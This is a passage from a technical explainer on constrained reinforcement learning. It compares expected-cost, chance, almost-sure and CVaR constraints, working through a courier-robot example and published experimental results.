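Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much discounting weakens the guarantee for counts of unsafe steps. They limit the discounted count to δ times the average discount weight. Without discounting, this keeps the probability of any unsafe step at or below δ. Discounting multiplies this bound by the ratio of the average weight to the last step's weight. For an episode of about 500 steps at γ = 0.99, these weights are 0.2 and 0.0066, so a nominal limit of 1% guarantees only that the probability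 is at most 30%. At γ = 0.999, the bound is 1.3%. These bounds cover the worst case, in which the unsafe step comes at the end of the episode.

Mestres and colleagues kept γ below 1 in their experiments because training worked better that way. A designer can compensate by dividing the budget by the same ratio, though this makes the policy more conservative. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) likewise relies on a discounted limit to control the probability of a violation only when γ is close to 1 and treatment is short enough.

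Discounting is accurate when an episode may stop after any step with probability 1 − γ, because the discounted sum is then equivalent to an ordinary sum over that episode. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) uses this equivalence. If the robot's work really had a 1% chance of ending at each step, it would seldom reach step 500, so harm at that step would deserve little weight. Most benchmark episodes instead run for up to 1,000 steps.

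In practice, the effect is milder than the formula suggests. Tetteh and Fleming note that the algorithms they tested learn from discounted costs but are evaluated on undiscounted totals. During learning, the discount usually runs from the current step rather than from the start of the episode. An action just before a crash at step 500 is therefore assigned nearly the full cost, and only actions taken hundreds of steps earlier are assigned little of it.

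J_C(π) also averages over starting states. Suppose 1% of the courier's trips start in a hospital district, and every crash happens there. The robot can then crash on 10% of those trips and still meet the budget, since 0.01 × 0.1 × 4,000 = 4. Markov's inequality still holds for the city as a whole, where one trip in 1,000 ends in a crash, but people in the hospital district face 100 times that risk. If no cost is negative, a group that accounts for a share g of episodes can have an average cost as high as d/g. For example, if 2% of a chatbot's users ask about self-harm, the average cost of the answers they receive can be 50 times the budget.

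Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, consider this a fatal flaw, in part because the constraint does not show which starting states are unsafe. They also note that percentile limits on cost have the same flaw if they pool all starting states. A rule that at most one trip in 1,000 may end in a crash would also allow the hospital district's 10%.

Safety from every starting state is not always possible. In one example of emergency braking, a car can slow down by at most 5 metres per second each second, so at 10 metres per second it needs 10 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 8 metres away at the start, every policy hits it. Such unavoidable collisions use up part of an average budget. If a designer raises the budget to allow for them, the higher budget also permits avoidable collisions from other starting states.

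### What belongs to the expectation and what to the cost

Capping, offsetting and discounting are faults in the cost definition, and the designer can fix them by recording each harm at full size, ruling out negative costs, and either removing the discount or tightening the budget. Markov's inequality then applies to the actual harm again, but the constraint still limits only the average.

The same is true of harms that don't simply add up. Suppose one treatment policy gives each of ten patients one extra tablet, and another gives one patient ten extra tablets and the others none. At a cost of 1 per extra tablet, both policies average 1 per patient, though only the second may be fatal. The designer can assign a higher cost to the tenth extra tablet than to the first, but only if the state records how many tablets the patient has already had.

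An expected cost averages over groups, so it doesn't reflect who is involved in the crashes, and changing the cost assigned to each crash doesn't fix this. Since a CMDP allows several costs, a designer can give one group, such as a hospital district, its own budget. This works only for groups that the designer has thought of in advance and can identify from the starting state.

A constraint on expected cost also allows one kind of harm to be traded for another. If a crash has a cost of 40,000 and a scuff has a cost of 4, preventing 10,000 scuffs frees enough budget for one more crash. An owner who rejects that trade needs a separate cost for crashes alone, with its own budget. If that cost is 1 for a trip with a crash and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of a crash on a trip, so the budget limits that probability.

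A fixed penalty weight w has all of these weaknesses. The fast route scores 10 − 4w in both the scuff version and the crash version, so no choice of w distinguishes them. The language model with five harmful responses in 100 would gain 0.45w from its negative average cost. Any cap, negative value or discount in the cost carries over into the penalised score. An exact penalty on the excess has the same problem because it also depends only on J_C(π). Adjusting the weight during training doesn't help. Tetteh and Fleming point out that two policies with the same average cost lead to the same multiplier update, however differently their costs are spread across episodes.

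## Chance constraints and constraints on every step

A chance constraint limits how often an episode may be too costly, whatever the average cost is. If C is the total cost of an episode, k a threshold and δ the allowed probability, it requires:

P(C > k) ≤ δ

Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced such constraints in 1959, for planning problems with uncertain quantities.

In reinforcement learning, the requirement often concerns states instead of a total cost. The designer marks some states as safe and requires the robot to stay in them for the whole episode:

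P(s_t is safe at every step t = 0, …, T) ≥ 1 − δ

This is the first constraint with k = 0 and an undiscounted cost of 1 for each unsafe step. It is much stricter than a limit on each step separately. If a robot has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe at each of 1,000 steps, every step meets a 1% limit, but only about one episode in 23,000 is safe throughout.

### The courier under a chance constraint

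Suppose the courier's owner allows at most one trip in 10,000 to cost more than 4, so k = 4 and δ = 0.0001. In the scuff version, a fast trip always costs exactly 4, so the robot may take the fast route every time. In the crash version, one fast trip in 1,000 exceeds the threshold. The share p of fast trips must satisfy 0.001p ≤ 0.0001, so the robot may take the fast route on at most one trip in ten. A limit on average cost would allow the same share of fast trips in both versions.

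| What happens on the fast route | Fast trips allowed if average cost ≤ 4 | Fast trips allowed if P(cost > 4) ≤ 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Every trip costs 4 | 100% | 100% |
| One trip in 1,000 costs 4,000 | 100% | 10% |
| One trip in 1,000 costs 4 million | 0.1% | 10% |
| Every trip costs 4.01 | 99.75% | 0.01% |

The last two rows show that a chance constraint ignores how far a cost exceeds the threshold. Making the crash 1,000 times worse leaves the answer at 10%, while making the scuff slightly worse nearly rules out the fast route. Within an episode, once the cost has passed the threshold, the constraint gives the robot no reason to limit further damage. Conditional value at risk, a stricter substitute, does respond to the size of the worst costs. A designer can also impose a chance constraint and an average budget together.

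### Why the constraint is hard to train on

Expected cost is a sum in which each step counts separately. Whether an episode exceeds a threshold depends on all its steps at once.

Suppose an episode is a day in which a robot makes two trips. Each fast trip has a 50% chance of a scrape, and at most 1% of days may have two scrapes. A robot that keeps no record of scrapes can go fast on one trip every day and on both trips on 4% of days, for an average of 1.04 fast trips a day. A robot that remembers whether it had a scrape on the first trip can average 1.52. It always goes fast on the first trip, then goes fast on the second whenever the first had no scrape and on 4% of the days when it did.

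Memory therefore helps under a chance constraint, but not in a CMDP. The occupancy measure is also no longer enough to check the constraint, because it gives how often the robot takes each action but not which actions fall in the same episode. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, point out that this breaks the linear structure behind the usual methods and generally makes the set of feasible policies non-convex.

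Gradient-based training has a second problem. Each episode counts as 1 if its cost exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, so the slope with respect to cost is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where the count jumps. Making crashes much milder, or near misses less near, doesn't change the count. Violations are also rare by design. At δ = 0.0001, a policy exactly at its limit would produce a violation in only about 0.3% of batches of 30 episodes.

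### Replacing the probability with an expected cost

The oldest remedy is to limit the expected number of unsafe steps to δ, as described earlier. By the union bound, the probability of at least one unsafe step is at most the sum of the probabilities that each step is unsafe. This sum is the expected number of unsafe steps, so the probability is also at most δ. The problem is then an ordinary CMDP, with standard gradients and a zero duality gap.

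*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* shows that this substitute has a solution if some policy keeps the probability of any unsafe step in an episode below δ/(T + 1). For δ = 1% and 1,000 steps, that is one unsafe episode in 100,000, although the designer asked only for one in 100. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a policy whose violations never last longer than one step can satisfy the substitute with 1% of its episodes unsafe.

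Chen and colleagues put a limit on the reward that the substitute's extra strictness can cost. If the learner can use any randomised policy, the best reward under the substitute falls short of the best reward under the chance constraint by at most:

λ̂ δ T/(T + 1)

Here λ̂ is the optimal multiplier of the substitute problem, the rate at which reward falls as the constraint on the share of unsafe steps tightens. The loss is small if safety requires giving up little reward or if δ is small, but a smaller δ can also raise λ̂. The same expression bounds the duality gap of the chance-constrained problem itself, for which the zero-duality-gap theorem no longer holds.

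### A policy gradient for the probability of staying safe

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gave what was to their knowledge the first explicit gradient of the probability itself:

∇P(safe) = E[ G Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t|s_t) ]

G is 1 if the whole episode was safe and 0 otherwise. The formula differentiates the action probabilities, not the step function, and makes every action in a safe episode more likely. In the usual policy gradient, an action gets credit only for the rewards that follow it, but here it gets credit for the whole episode, because one early violation makes the episode unsafe.

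An unsafe episode contributes nothing to this estimate, so a learner that starts out unsafe in nearly every episode gets almost no signal. The 2023 version replaces G at each step with the estimated probability of staying safe from then on, provided the episode has been safe so far. The learner can then learn something about the first 80 actions of an episode that becomes unsafe at step 80. Chen and colleagues proved that these weights vary less than G. They concede that the proof leaves out the ∇ log π terms, so it does not quite show that the gradient estimate varies less.

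After an unsafe episode, the multiplier λ rises by η(1 − δ), and after a safe one it falls by ηδ. With δ = 5%, one unsafe episode cancels 19 safe ones, so λ is steady when one episode in 20 is unsafe. As with most multiplier methods, the guarantee covers the average over all policies during training, not the final policy.

### Probabilistic against cumulative constraints

Chen and colleagues compared their method with a limit on expected cost in several simulations. In the first, a point had to reach a goal among five obstacles. They trained policies with a range of fixed weights on each kind of safety signal and tested them in 500 episodes. At equal levels of safety, the policies trained on the probability earned more reward. They also did so in a task with one obstacle and a less flexible class of policies.

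In the second simulation, a lunar lander had to touch down while keeping its speed below 0.9 at every step. The target was for 95% of landings to be safe throughout. Chen and colleagues trained each method ten times and tested every run on 200 landings.

| Training method | Landings safe throughout |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Limit on expected cost | 89.0% |
| Probability gradient, 2022 version | 93.3% |
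| Probability gradient, 2023 version | 95.3% |

Only the last method reached the target, and its return was close to that of the unconstrained lander. The comparison partly reflects training, however. Any policy that satisfied the union-bound substitute would have been safe in at least 95% of landings, so the learner that reached 89.0% must either have missed that constraint or trained under a looser one.

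They also ran two Safety Gym tasks, with these results:

| Method | PointGoal1 return | PointGoal1 safety (%) | CarGoal1 return | CarGoal1 safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.8 ± 5.2 | 80.6 ± 14.0 | 17.7 ± 2.9 | 79.9 ± 39.9 |
| Limit on expected cost | 5.6 ± 5.9 | 89.4 ± 14.4 | 7.9 ± 7.4 | 89.4 ± 29.8 |
| Probability gradient, 2023 version | 6.8 ± 6.1 | 94.3 ± 5.3 | 14.6 ± 2.3 | 99.1 ± 2.0 |

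The advantage is clearest in CarGoal1. Results for the first two methods vary so widely there that a few very unsafe ones probably account for the lower averages. In PointGoal1, both constrained methods lost more than half of the return, and the differences between them are well within the spread.

### Chance constraints on real robots

In work published in November 2026, Mestres and colleagues tried the direct constraint on a harder problem, but it tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is so sparse. They instead used a smoothed version of the union-bound substitute. An unsafe step has a cost of almost 1, and a safe step has a tiny negative cost that grows in size as the robot moves away from danger. Near misses therefore have a higher cost than comfortable distances, which gives the learner a gradient to follow.

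The algorithm has no penalty weight and does not carry a multiplier from one round to the next. It computes an ordinary PPO update and keeps it if the constraint is predicted to hold. Otherwise, it takes the closest update that is predicted to satisfy the constraint.

They trained policies in simulation for a Unitree G1 humanoid with δ = 0.1. The robot had to keep its body nearly upright and at least 0.67 metres high when walking, stay at least 0.4 metres high when squatting, and keep its body and head below 0.2 metres when crawling. A small Crazyflie drone, with δ = 0.05, had to stay at least 0.1 metres from the arena's edge and from obstacles, some of which flew towards it. Training took between 520 and 790 million simulated steps, and the policies then ran on the physical robots without further training.

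Over five training runs per task, the humanoid broke its limits in far fewer episodes than one trained with plain PPO and earned similar reward. On squatting, the only task with a full set of comparison methods, the method was safer than PPO-Lagrangian at almost the same reward and beat CPO on both safety and reward. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well when the penalty weight was well chosen, but the right weight varied greatly between tasks.

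The values of δ here are targets, not guarantees. Mestres and colleagues trained the humanoid with γ = 0.99 on 500-step episodes, for which the discounting effect described earlier turns a nominal 10% into a bound above 100%. They acknowledge that the theoretical guarantees are loose and that the experiments do not meet several of the assumptions, so the evidence for these policies comes from their observed violation rates.

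### Making the remaining budget part of the state

The courier with two trips a day did better when it took the first scrape into account. It only had to track how much of its allowance was left, not its full history. Adding this number to the state makes a chance-constrained problem much like an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

Let b be the remaining budget. It starts at the threshold k and falls by the cost of each step, and the episode violates the constraint if b drops below zero. If q(s,b,t) is the probability that this happens by the end of the episode, then for a policy that takes action a:

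q(s,b,t) = Σ_(s′) P(s′|s,a) q(s′, b − c(s,a), t + 1)

At the end, q is 1 if b is negative and 0 otherwise. The probability of a violation can therefore be computed one step at a time, like an expected reward. This makes the problem larger, because the table needs an entry for every combination of state, budget level and time.

In September 2026, Lu and Yi used this recursion to build a learning method for small problems with unknown transition probabilities. They round the starting budget down and every cost up, so rounding errors can only make a policy look less safe. They then sample each state-action pair n times and find the range of transition probabilities that fits the data. At each step of the recursion, they assume the worst case in that range. They call the resulting upper bound on the violation probability a Bellman distributional certificate.

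One set of samples can certify every policy at once, including a policy chosen after looking at the data. Testing policies one by one would need new samples for each, and the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Up to logarithmic factors and a constant, the total number of samples needed is:

|S||A| ( 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) )

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and ε is the tolerated loss of reward. The margin ρ is how far the comparison policy stays below δ. Lu and Yi proved that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. The first term is the same as for a problem without constraints, so a chance constraint is less demanding on data than its reputation suggests.

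It may still require a lot of computation. The theorem assumes a solver that finds a near-optimal certified policy, but does not bound how long that takes. It also covers only deterministic policies and problems in which each action has a limited number of possible outcomes.

Lu and Yi tested the method on a simulated electricity grid with 14 connection points and one battery, which could charge, discharge or stay idle. They allowed the discounted severity of line overloads to exceed 0.3 with a probability of at most 15%. The competing method limited the expected severity to 0.045, which guarantees the same 15% limit by Markov's inequality.

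| Samples per state-action pair | Return with certificates | Return with expected-cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4.4638 in all 60 trials | No policy found |
| 20,000 | – | 4.4527 |
| 1,000,000 | – | 4.4549 |
| Transition probabilities known | 4.4638 | 4.4553 |

The expected-cost limit is stricter than necessary, so the competing method could never reach the best return, but the loss is only 0.2%. The methods differ more in how much data they need. The competing method couldn't certify a policy at any tested size up to 10,000 samples per pair.

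For problems too large for a table, Lu and Yi train a randomised policy by gradients, with the remaining budget as one of its inputs. They then test the finished policy on new episodes and reject it if the estimated violation probability plus a margin of ρ/2 exceeds δ. With ρ = 0.01 and 95% confidence, testing one constraint takes about 74,000 episodes. For the courier's δ of 0.0001, ρ can be at most 0.0002, which raises the number to more than 180 million.

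### When no violation is allowed

Some requirements do not allow a positive δ. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) give the example of landing a plane, where a 0.99 probability of success may not be enough. They require the total cost to stay within the budget with probability one ("almost surely").

Their method also tracks the remaining budget, b. With discounted costs, the update is b ← (b − c)/γ, where dividing by γ keeps the rule the same at every step. An infinite penalty as soon as b is negative replaces the constraint. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process that needs no multiplier, so any standard algorithm can train on it. Because the policy takes the budget as an input, it can also learn to handle a range of budgets.

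A computer cannot train on infinite penalties, so Sootla and colleagues use a large number n. They prove that the optimal values approach those of the original problem as n grows. The rarer the violations, the larger n has to be. Suppose the courier robot scores −n on any trip that exceeds the budget of 4. In the crash version, the fast route then averages 9.99 − 0.001n, so the robot takes it on every trip unless n exceeds 3,990. If only one trip in a million ended in a crash, n would have to be about 4 million. At any finite n, the method is a penalty method, and the policy it learns can still allow catastrophes that are rare enough.

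Including the remaining budget in the state doesn't ensure good training either. In the comparison by Tomilin and colleagues described earlier, PPO with this addition kept even its average cost within the budget on only a quarter of the tasks.

### Feasible states and impossible requirements

At δ = 0, the first question is whether any policy can comply. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) distinguish safe states from feasible ones in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A state is safe if there is no violation at that moment, and feasible if some policy can start there and never cause one. The car described earlier, which needs 10 metres to stop and is 8 metres from an obstacle, is in a safe state but not a feasible one.

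Ganai and colleagues identify feasible states by training a network to estimate φ(s), the probability that a policy starting in s ever causes a violation. This probability is 1 if s is unsafe. Otherwise, it is the average of φ over the possible next states, so a learner can estimate it one step at a time. A state is feasible if its φ is zero under some policy.

There may be no such state. If the courier's slow route also ended in a crash once in a billion trips, no policy would satisfy δ = 0, and the constraint would not reflect that the slow route is a million times safer. Ganai and colleagues note that in random environments even the best policy has some chance of a violation from a large part of the state space, so a strict yes-or-no definition of feasibility is too conservative to be practical.

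A learner also needs an objective for infeasible states. An earlier method minimised the worst single future violation, but this allows any number of slightly smaller violations, and the learner may never return to safety. Ganai and colleagues instead minimise the discounted sum of violations. They prove that in deterministic environments the learner then returns to the feasible states whenever it can, if γ is close enough to 1. In random environments, they use φ under the safest policy to shift the objective gradually from earning reward to reducing violations.

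### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier reflects only the average over starting states, so it can't protect a group such as the hospital district described earlier. The alternative is to give each state its own constraint and multiplier. Since a continuous problem has infinitely many states, *Feasible Actor-Critic* trained a neural network that takes a state and returns its multiplier, λ(s).

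A network that sets λ for each state oscillates more than a single multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons besides the usual lag. When the network raises λ near a hazard, it also raises λ in similar states that are harmless. And once the policy avoids the hazard, little new training data comes from there, so the network can lose the high λ it had learned.

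They add the squared penalty of the augmented Lagrangian, which acts without delay. They also change how the network learns. If F(s) is the expected discounted number of violations from state s, each round computes the value that λ should have:

target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

Here ρ is the strength of the squared penalty. Ordinary regression then fits the network to these targets. The older method adjusted the network's parameters in the direction of the violation, which can change λ in a given state by much more or less than intended.

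Because F is never negative, a limit of zero would let the target rise but never fall. Zhang and colleagues relax the limit to F(s) ≤ 0.1 to avoid overly cautious policies. At γ = 0.99, this limit permits roughly one unsafe step in 1,000 if violations are spread evenly, compared with 25 in 1,000 under the usual Safety Gym budget.

They trained the method five times on each of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. It had the best combination of return and cost overall, and it oscillated much less than the older multiplier network. On the Button tasks, the competing methods either exceeded their limits badly or were too conservative to perform well. The learned multipliers made physical sense, since the region of high λ around an obstacle widened as the robot's speed and braking distance increased. The convergence proof is less informative because it assumes that reward is concave and F convex in the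 policy, which is not generally true of neural networks.

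## Constraints on conditional value at risk

A chance constraint limits how often an episode may be too costly, but not how costly it may then be. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) combines the two in one number, the average cost of the worst share α of episodes. With α = 0.01, it is the average over the costliest 1%. If C is the total cost of an episode, the constraint is:

CVaR_α(C) ≤ d

The value at risk, VaR_α(C), is the smallest cost that at most a share α of episodes exceed. The limit VaR_α(C) ≤ k is a chance constraint, because it is equivalent to P(C > k) ≤ α.

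Rockafellar and Uryasev, who worked on financial portfolios, showed in 2000 that CVaR can be calculated without first finding the worst episodes:

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of ν + E[(C − ν)₊]/α

Here ν is a trial threshold, and (C − ν)₊ is the amount by which the cost exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. Raising ν by one unit adds 1 to the first term and subtracts P(C > ν)/α from the second. The sum falls as long as more than a share α of episodes cost more than ν, and it stops falling at the value at risk. Any other ν either gives the same result or overestimates the conditional value at risk.

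### What the limit allows the courier

If CVaR_α(C) is at most d, then at most a share α of episodes cost more than d. Otherwise, the worst share α would consist entirely of episodes that cost more than d, and their average cost would exceed d. The converse fails. When the courier always takes the fast route in the crash version, only 0.1% of trips cost more than 4, but the worst 1% cost 400 on average.

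Suppose the courier's owner sets α = 0.01 and a limit of 4. In the scuff version, no trip costs more than 4, so the robot may always take the fast route. In the crash version, a robot that goes fast on a share p of trips crashes on 0.001p of all trips. Crashes make up at most a tenth of the worst 1% of trips, and the rest of that 1% cost nothing, so the CVaR is 0.001p × 4,000/0.01 = 400p. To stay within the limit, the robot may go fast on at most one trip in 100 (p = 0.01), which means one crash in 100,000 trips and an average reward of 6.04.

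| What happens on the fast route | Fast trips allowed if P(cost > 4) ≤ 0.01 | Fast trips allowed if CVaR ≤ 4 at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Every trip costs 4 | 100% | 100% |
| One trip in 1,000 costs 4,000 | 100% | 1% |
| One trip in 1,000 costs 4 million | 100% | 0.001% |
| Every trip costs 4.01 | 1% | Just under 1% |

Unlike the chance constraint, the CVaR constraint allows fewer crashes as crashes become more severe. But it is just as abrupt for a scuff that costs 4.01, because once more than 1% of trips cost that much, the average of the worst 1% is at least 4.01 and exceeds the limit.

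An example in *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) has the same feature. In each episode an agent can move twice, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 per move, and the limit is 1.95. If it takes each move 90% of the time, its average cost is only 1.8, but 81% of episodes cost 2, which exceeds the limit. Yang and colleagues consider such a policy unacceptable where safety is critical. A CVaR limit of 1.95 at α = 0.1 would prevent most of these excesses, which are only 0.05 each, but it would greatly reduce the reward. It would allow the second move in at most 9.5% of episodes, so the agent could earn about 1.1 per episode, compared with 1.95 under a limit on the average.

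### Three quantities at three speeds

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, built a training algorithm on the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. (Their α is the share of episodes outside the tail, so their 0.99 is 0.01 here.) In the terms used so far, the Lagrangian is:

L(π, ν, λ) = J_R(π) − λ( ν + E[(C − ν)₊]/α − d )

After each batch of episodes, the algorithm updates three quantities:

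1. The threshold ν rises if more than a share α of the episodes cost more than ν, and falls if fewer do.
2. The policy moves towards higher reward minus λ/α for each unit of cost above ν.
3. The multiplier λ rises if ν plus the average excess divided by α is above d, and falls if it is below.

All three step sizes shrink during training, but at different rates. As in Borkar's analysis, λ changes more slowly than the policy. The threshold ν changes fastest, so it can track the value at risk of the current policy. While ν is wrong, the algorithm overestimates the CVaR, apart from sampling error, which tends to make λ too large and so favors safety. The algorithm also caps λ and doubles the cap if λ gets stuck at it.

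Chow and colleagues proved that the policy converges with probability one to a locally optimal policy, meaning one that no small change can improve. The proof requires finitely many states and actions, episodes of bounded length and at least one policy strictly within the limit. The locally optimal policy may not be the best overall, and policies tried during training may exceed the limit.

The policy also has to depend on the cost accumulated so far in the episode, because a unit of cost carries no penalty while the total is below ν and a penalty of λ/α above it. In one version of the algorithm, Chow and colleagues therefore add a counter to the state, like the remaining budget under a chance constraint but starting at ν. If the counter is below zero at the end of the episode, the learner receives a penalty of λ/α for each unit of the shortfall, so costs incurred after the counter passes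 zero still increase the penalty. For fixed ν and λ, the result is an ordinary Markov decision process.

Chow and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that a deterministic policy with access to the time, the state and the accumulated cost can be optimal under a CVaR constraint. The claim holds when CVaR is the objective being minimised, because fixing ν at its best value leaves an ordinary problem with a single score. It can fail when CVaR is a constraint. In the crash version of the courier example, the best policy goes fast on 1% of trips, but the only feasible deterministic policy always goes slow.

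### A duality gap for the courier

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, object that nobody had shown how solutions of such a Lagrangian relate to the original constrained problem. The courier example shows that this difficulty is real.

Suppose the limit in the scuff version with α = 0.01 is lowered from 4 to 2. The CVaR is 400p until p, the fraction of fast trips, reaches 1%, and 4 from there on. The best feasible policy therefore goes fast on 0.5% of trips and earns 6.02. For a given λ, however, the first 1% of fast trips incurs the whole penalty and further fast trips add nothing to it, so the best policy is always one of the extremes. "Always slow" scores 6 + 2λ and "always fast" scores 10 − 2λ. The higher of the two is lowest at λ = 1, where both are 8, so the duality gap is 1.98. In the earlier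 examples, the constrained optimum at least tied with other policies at the best λ, but here it scores 6.02, against 8 for either extreme.

The gap arises because the CVaR of a random mixture of policies is not generally the average of their CVaRs. "Always slow" has a CVaR of 0 and "always fast" has a CVaR of 4, but a robot that tosses a fair coin between them has a CVaR of 4, not 2. The proof of zero duality gap relied on the fact that averaging policies' occupancy measures also averages their expected costs. CVaR's convexity, often given as a reason to use it, concerns averaging two costs within the same episode, whereas a randomised policy switches between costs from one episode to the next.

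Fixing ν removes the problem, because the constraint then limits the expected value of ν + (C − ν)₊/α. This is an ordinary expected cost, so the theorem by Paternain and colleagues applies as long as some policy is strictly within the limit. For the courier at ν = 0, the constraint is 400p ≤ 2, the multiplier is 0.01, and the solution is again to make 0.5% of trips fast.

Lee and colleagues therefore choose ν first and then solve for λ and the policy. They proved that this order recovers the constrained optimum if strictly feasible policies exist for a range of thresholds that includes the best one. In practice nobody knows that range, so the algorithm searches for ν by gradient steps and may end at a poor value. Lee and colleagues leave open whether full duality holds without conditions. If full duality means choosing λ before ν, the courier's gap of 1.98 shows that it does not.

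### Risk per episode and risk per step

CVaR belongs to a family of risk measures called optimised certainty equivalents. The other members replace (C − ν)₊/α in the formula with different functions of C − ν. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026), they include entropic risk, which weights large costs exponentially, and a trade-off between mean and variance. The duality result by Lee and colleagues covers the whole family.

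However, they apply the risk measure to the costs of single steps, not to the total cost of an episode. Their CVaR is the average cost of the worst fraction α of steps, with later steps discounted. This makes the problem easier, because what a step adds to the measure depends only on that step and the policy doesn't need to track accumulated cost. They also consider it an advantage that a small α makes the measure sensitive to bad steps far in the future, which barely affect an ordinary discounted sum.

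The change of unit matters most when costs are 0 or 1, as in Safety Gym. If a share q of steps is unsafe and q is at most α, the CVaR per step is q/α. With α = 0.01, a CVaR limit of 0.5 is the same as an ordinary budget of 0.5% unsafe steps. Ignoring discounting, a robot that is unsafe throughout one episode in 200 gets the same CVaR as one that is unsafe for five steps in every 1,000-step episode. The measure is more informative when costs are graded. In their velocity tasks, Lee and colleagues applied it to the robot's speed rather than the benchmark's count of violations.

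The convergence theorem is weaker than the duality result. It assumes that a standard algorithm returns a nearly optimal policy at every update of ν and λ. The search then approaches a stationary point, where small changes no longer help but which may not be the best solution. With noisy gradients, the bound on the number of updates grows as 1/ε⁸, so halving the error ε multiplies the bound by 256. The algorithm returns one of its policies at random, so its guarantee has the same weakness as guarantees for the average iterate.

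### Predicting the whole distribution of costs

The algorithm by Chow and colleagues learns about risk only from the episodes in the tail. An alternative is to train a critic, a network that predicts the cost still to come after an action, to predict its distribution as well as its mean. CVaR then follows from the prediction. Yang and colleagues took this approach in Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), an extension of SAC-Lagrangian. The 2021 version predicts a mean and a variance and assumes that the cost has a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, for which:

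CVaR_α(C) = mean + standard deviation × φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α

Here φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. The factor multiplying the standard deviation is about 0.80 at α = 0.5, 1.75 at α = 0.1 and 2.67 at α = 0.01.

The costs of rare disasters do not follow a Gaussian distribution. The next table lists three fast routes with the same average cost of 4 and the same CVaR at α = 0.01. It also shows the CVaR estimate that the Gaussian formula gives for each route, even when the critic knows the mean and variance exactly.

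| What happens on the fast route | True CVaR | Gaussian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One trip in 100 costs 400 | 400 | 110 |
| One trip in 1,000 costs 4,000 | 400 | 341 |
| One trip in a million costs 4 million | 400 | 10,665 |

The estimate is much too low when the disaster is about as likely as α, and much too high when it is far rarer. Yang, Simão and colleagues themselves warned of the underestimate in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (2022). They built a simulated game in which some episodes end early, so total costs cluster around two values. With α = 0.1, the Gaussian version exceeded its CVaR limit.

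The 2022 version replaces the bell curve with a network that takes a number between 0 and 1 as an extra input and returns the corresponding quantile of the cost. For an input of 0.95, it returns the cost that 5% of outcomes exceed. Averaging the outputs for inputs between 1 − α and 1 gives the CVaR. This version met the limit in the same game. In principle, a large enough network can represent any distribution, but Yang and colleagues note that the loss function they use to stabilise training may bias the quantiles.

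Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, bound the effect of such errors. If the predicted quantiles have a root mean square error of e over the whole distribution, the CVaR is off by at most e/√α, which is 10e at α = 0.01. The theorem doesn't give the size of e, which may be large without any sign of it if the network's training data included no disasters. Partly for this reason, they adjust the multiplier using the CVaR of recent episodes rather than the critic's prediction, though the policy update still relies on the critic.

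WCSAC's definition of safety also differs from a limit on whole episodes because it requires the CVaR of the remaining cost to be within d at every step. If a robot has already incurred a cost of 24, the constraint applies only to the cost still to come. Even a limit that holds from every starting state need not hold for all episodes together. Suppose half of the courier's trips start in a district where 5% of trips cost 20, and half in one where 15% cost 10. At α = 0.1, the CVaR is 10 in each district but 12.5 for the whole city, because the worst tenth of all trips includes every trip with a cost from both districts.

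During training, WCSAC adjusts a single multiplier based on the average predicted CVaR over stored states, so safe states can offset dangerous ones. Yang and colleagues point out that each exact policy update improves the weighted score of reward and risk, but this doesn't ensure that the final policy meets the limit in any given state.

### A trust region for CVaR

Kim and Oh (2022) say in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* that WCSAC can be too cautious after early violations raise its multipliers. Their method works like CPO, but limits the predicted CVaR instead of the predicted average cost. It also reuses old data, and shrinks the trust region when the current policy has moved far from the policies that collected it.

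Kim and Oh proved that the new policy's CVaR can exceed the prediction by at most a constant times D₁D₂. D₁ is the largest difference in action probabilities between the new policy and the one that collected the data, and D₂ is the same difference between the new policy and the current one. At γ = 0.99, the constant is at least 39,600ε, where ε is again the largest change in expected later cost from a single action. If D₁ and D₂ are both 0.1, the bound on the excess is at least 396ε, which is as loose as CPO's bound.

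The practical algorithm omits the extra term because including it would allow only tiny updates, and relies on the trust region instead. It therefore has no proven limit on CVaR. The theorem also assumes Gaussian costs, so it would not cover the crash version even if the algorithm included the term.

### When the best plan looks wrong midway

Suppose a bridge on the courier's route is closed on 10% of trips, and the robot finds out only when it gets there. The trip costs nothing if the bridge is open. Otherwise, the robot chooses between two options with the same reward. A detour always costs 10. A shortcut costs 40 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 8. The owner wants the lowest possible CVaR at α = 0.1.

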